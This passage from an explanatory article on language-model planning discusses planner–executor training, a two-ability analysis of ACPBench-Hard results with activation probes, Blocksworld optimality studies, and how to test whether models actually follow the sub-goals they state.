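| Planner alone | 80.0% | 18.4% | 49.2% |
| Same kind of preference training, no planner at any stage | 81.4% | 24.0% | 52.7% |

Removing the planner after training lowered the system's score by only 3 points. The executor alone still scored 3 points higher than a model that had never had a planner, so it kept about half of the system's advantage on these problems without any sub-goals from the planner. Training with written sub-goals had evidently improved the executor's own reasoning. The executor may have learned to form similar sub-goals internally, or to write them into its detailed work.

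Even the remaining 3 points are not clearly due to the content of the sub-goals. An executor trained with descriptions might do slightly worse without them because the format is unfamiliar. Giving it descriptions from a different problem would test this. An executor can also ignore a sub-goal it receives, as agents sometimes ignore their plans.

### Two abilities in planning tasks

Success on planning benchmarks is the most common evidence that models can plan, but it is hard to interpret if "planning" covers several abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a division in ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 open-ended questions about formally defined planning problems. Some questions are local, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern the whole space of possible states.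 A reachability question asks what can ever become true from the present state, and a landmark question asks for facts that must hold at some point in every successful plan. Landmarks are in effect sub-goals that no plan can avoid. In the earlier Blocksworld example, "b3 is clear" is a landmark because no plan can move b3 without clearing it.

The researchers tested 11 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, after a reasoning trace, or as agents that kept files of visited states and dead ends. Huang and colleagues then fitted statistical models from educational testing to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities that cannot make up for each other:

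P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are a question's demands on them. Suppose θ₁ exceeds b₁ by 3 and θ₂ falls short of b₂ by 1. The two factors are then 0.95 and 0.27, and their product, the chance of a correct answer, is 0.26. If θ₁ rises by 2, the chance increases only to 0.27.

The first ability (θ₁) mostly affects local questions about actions, and the second (θ₂) mostly affects questions about reachability and landmarks. In the Qwen3.5 models, reasoning traces raised θ₁ by an estimated 1.81 and lowered θ₂ by 0.39. The agent's files raised θ₁ by 1.97 and lowered θ₂ by 1.19. Larger models also had a much higher θ₁ but hardly any more θ₂. The lack of clear gains in θ₂ may be partly because almost no model could answer the questions about which actions can ever become possible (2.9 per cent correct on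 average).

If this division is right, writing more helps a model carry out and check steps much more than it helps the model see which states are reachable. In the first attempt at the Countdown puzzle, for example, checking that 25 + 4 = 29 involves only that step, but whether "make 29" is a good sub-goal depends on whether 32 can still be reached from 29, 30 and 3.

#### What the models know but don't say

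Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5 models candidate answers and asked whether each was valid. Probes trained on the models' activations classified the candidates correctly 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for the models' own answers. In 32 per cent of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong. The gap was widest for questions about the effects of actions, where the probe reached 88 per cent accuracy. For landmarks it reached only about 58 per cent, so it found less information about validity that the model could have expressed.

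The probe has an advantage because the researchers trained it on correct labels for this task, and it may have learned a shortcut. Still, the result suggests that a wrong statement in a trace is poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant information. It is weaker evidence about sub-goals, because a model that can recognise a valid answer may not use that information to choose a step.

#### Supplying the missing information

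The researchers then gave Qwen3.5-27B verified information about the reachable states. In a second condition, the model had to write a program to work out those states, and in a third, it had a memory of its earlier attempts.

| Questions about | Reasoning trace | Information supplied | Own program | Memory of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable facts | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
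| Reachable actions | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read a list of reachable states but cannot produce one. The first row supports this well. Many of the programs failed because the model had described the problem incorrectly, and every program that produced a correct list also gave the correct answer. The second row does not fit this conclusion, because the supplied information did not help with landmarks, while a general-purpose memory did. The two kinds of question may need different things, even if a single statistical ability accounts for both.

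On questions about reachable facts, a false list that supported a wrong answer lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 22.8 points, while irrelevant text of the same length had no detectable effect. So a pretrained model responded to the content of the text, but that text was in the prompt, not in the model's own trace.

### Blocksworld, plain and disguised

Frontier models have done far better on complete planning problems than one might expect from ACPBench-Hard. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, from Google DeepMind, summarises 2025 work by Corrêa and colleagues in which GPT-5 matched LAMA, an established planning program, on standard benchmarks. The frontier models they tested solved Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models also kept much of their ability when the researchers replaced meaningful names with obscure ones, so their success did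 not depend entirely on familiar words.

The DeepMind study asks whether the plans are as short as possible. In its main problems, the goal is to collect blocks from separate towers and stack them, and the shortest plan has a length of

2 × (blocks on top of the required blocks) + 2 × (number of required blocks − 1)

Putting b3 on b16, when one has seven blocks on top of it and the other has three, takes 22 actions, two for each of the ten blocks on top and two for b3 itself. LAMA failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans when a problem required more than about 25 blocks. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for some problems that required more than 100 blocks.

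The detailed results are less impressive than the abstract's claim that the models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision". In the series with a growing number of required blocks, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58 per cent of problems and found the shortest plan in 21 per cent. Nearly two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary, though perhaps not by much. When each tower held two required blocks, the success rate stayed about the same, but the share of shortest plans halved to 10 per cent and valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent too long.

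The researchers also disguised the problems as abstract graphs, without mentioning blocks, towers or tables. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at about 90 required blocks and failed consistently after 150. When height, width and number of goals all grew together, it solved even larger problems in the disguised version than in the original, though it also began making mistakes at smaller sizes. These results are good evidence that the model wasn't simply recalling Blocksworld solutions. It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from losing the familiar words, because graph problems of this kind are also a less common format.

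### Why success and stated sub-goals come apart

These Blocksworld problems need very little search. A solver can clear every required block and then build the tower from the bottom up, and this routine works with any number of blocks. LAMA doesn't have this routine built in, so it has to search a space that grows very rapidly as blocks are added. A model that has learned the routine can produce a perfect plan without comparing alternatives. It may write "clear b3 first", but deleting that sentence might change nothing, since the routine would lead to the same move.

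This also helps to reconcile the results with ACPBench-Hard. A model can follow such a routine without being able to list which states are reachable. The weaker plans for towers with two required blocks fit this account, because clearing one tower at a time is then no longer the most efficient method. (The ACPBench-Hard models were also much smaller, so frontier models may be better at reachability as well.)

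Models can succeed in other ways without stating sub-goals. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7 per cent of the corridor mazes after training on solutions alone, and it may have represented parts of the route internally. In Countdown, reinforcement learning made sub-goal statements rarer while accuracy rose.

A model that states sub-goals can also fail for several reasons. It may choose a good sub-goal and then make an arithmetic mistake. It may correctly carry out every step towards a sub-goal that can't lead to the solution, as with "make 29". Or it may state a good sub-goal and act on something else. Only the last kind of failure is evidence against the sub-goal being a plan.

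An evaluator using success rates should therefore choose problems that have no standard routine and that the model solves about half the time. She can then start the trace with "make 8", "make 2" or filler, as in the earlier tests, and compare success rates over many attempts. If the model succeeds less often with "make 2" than with filler, and its "make 2" attempts begin by making 2, it is following the target and not just benefiting from a hint about the answer.
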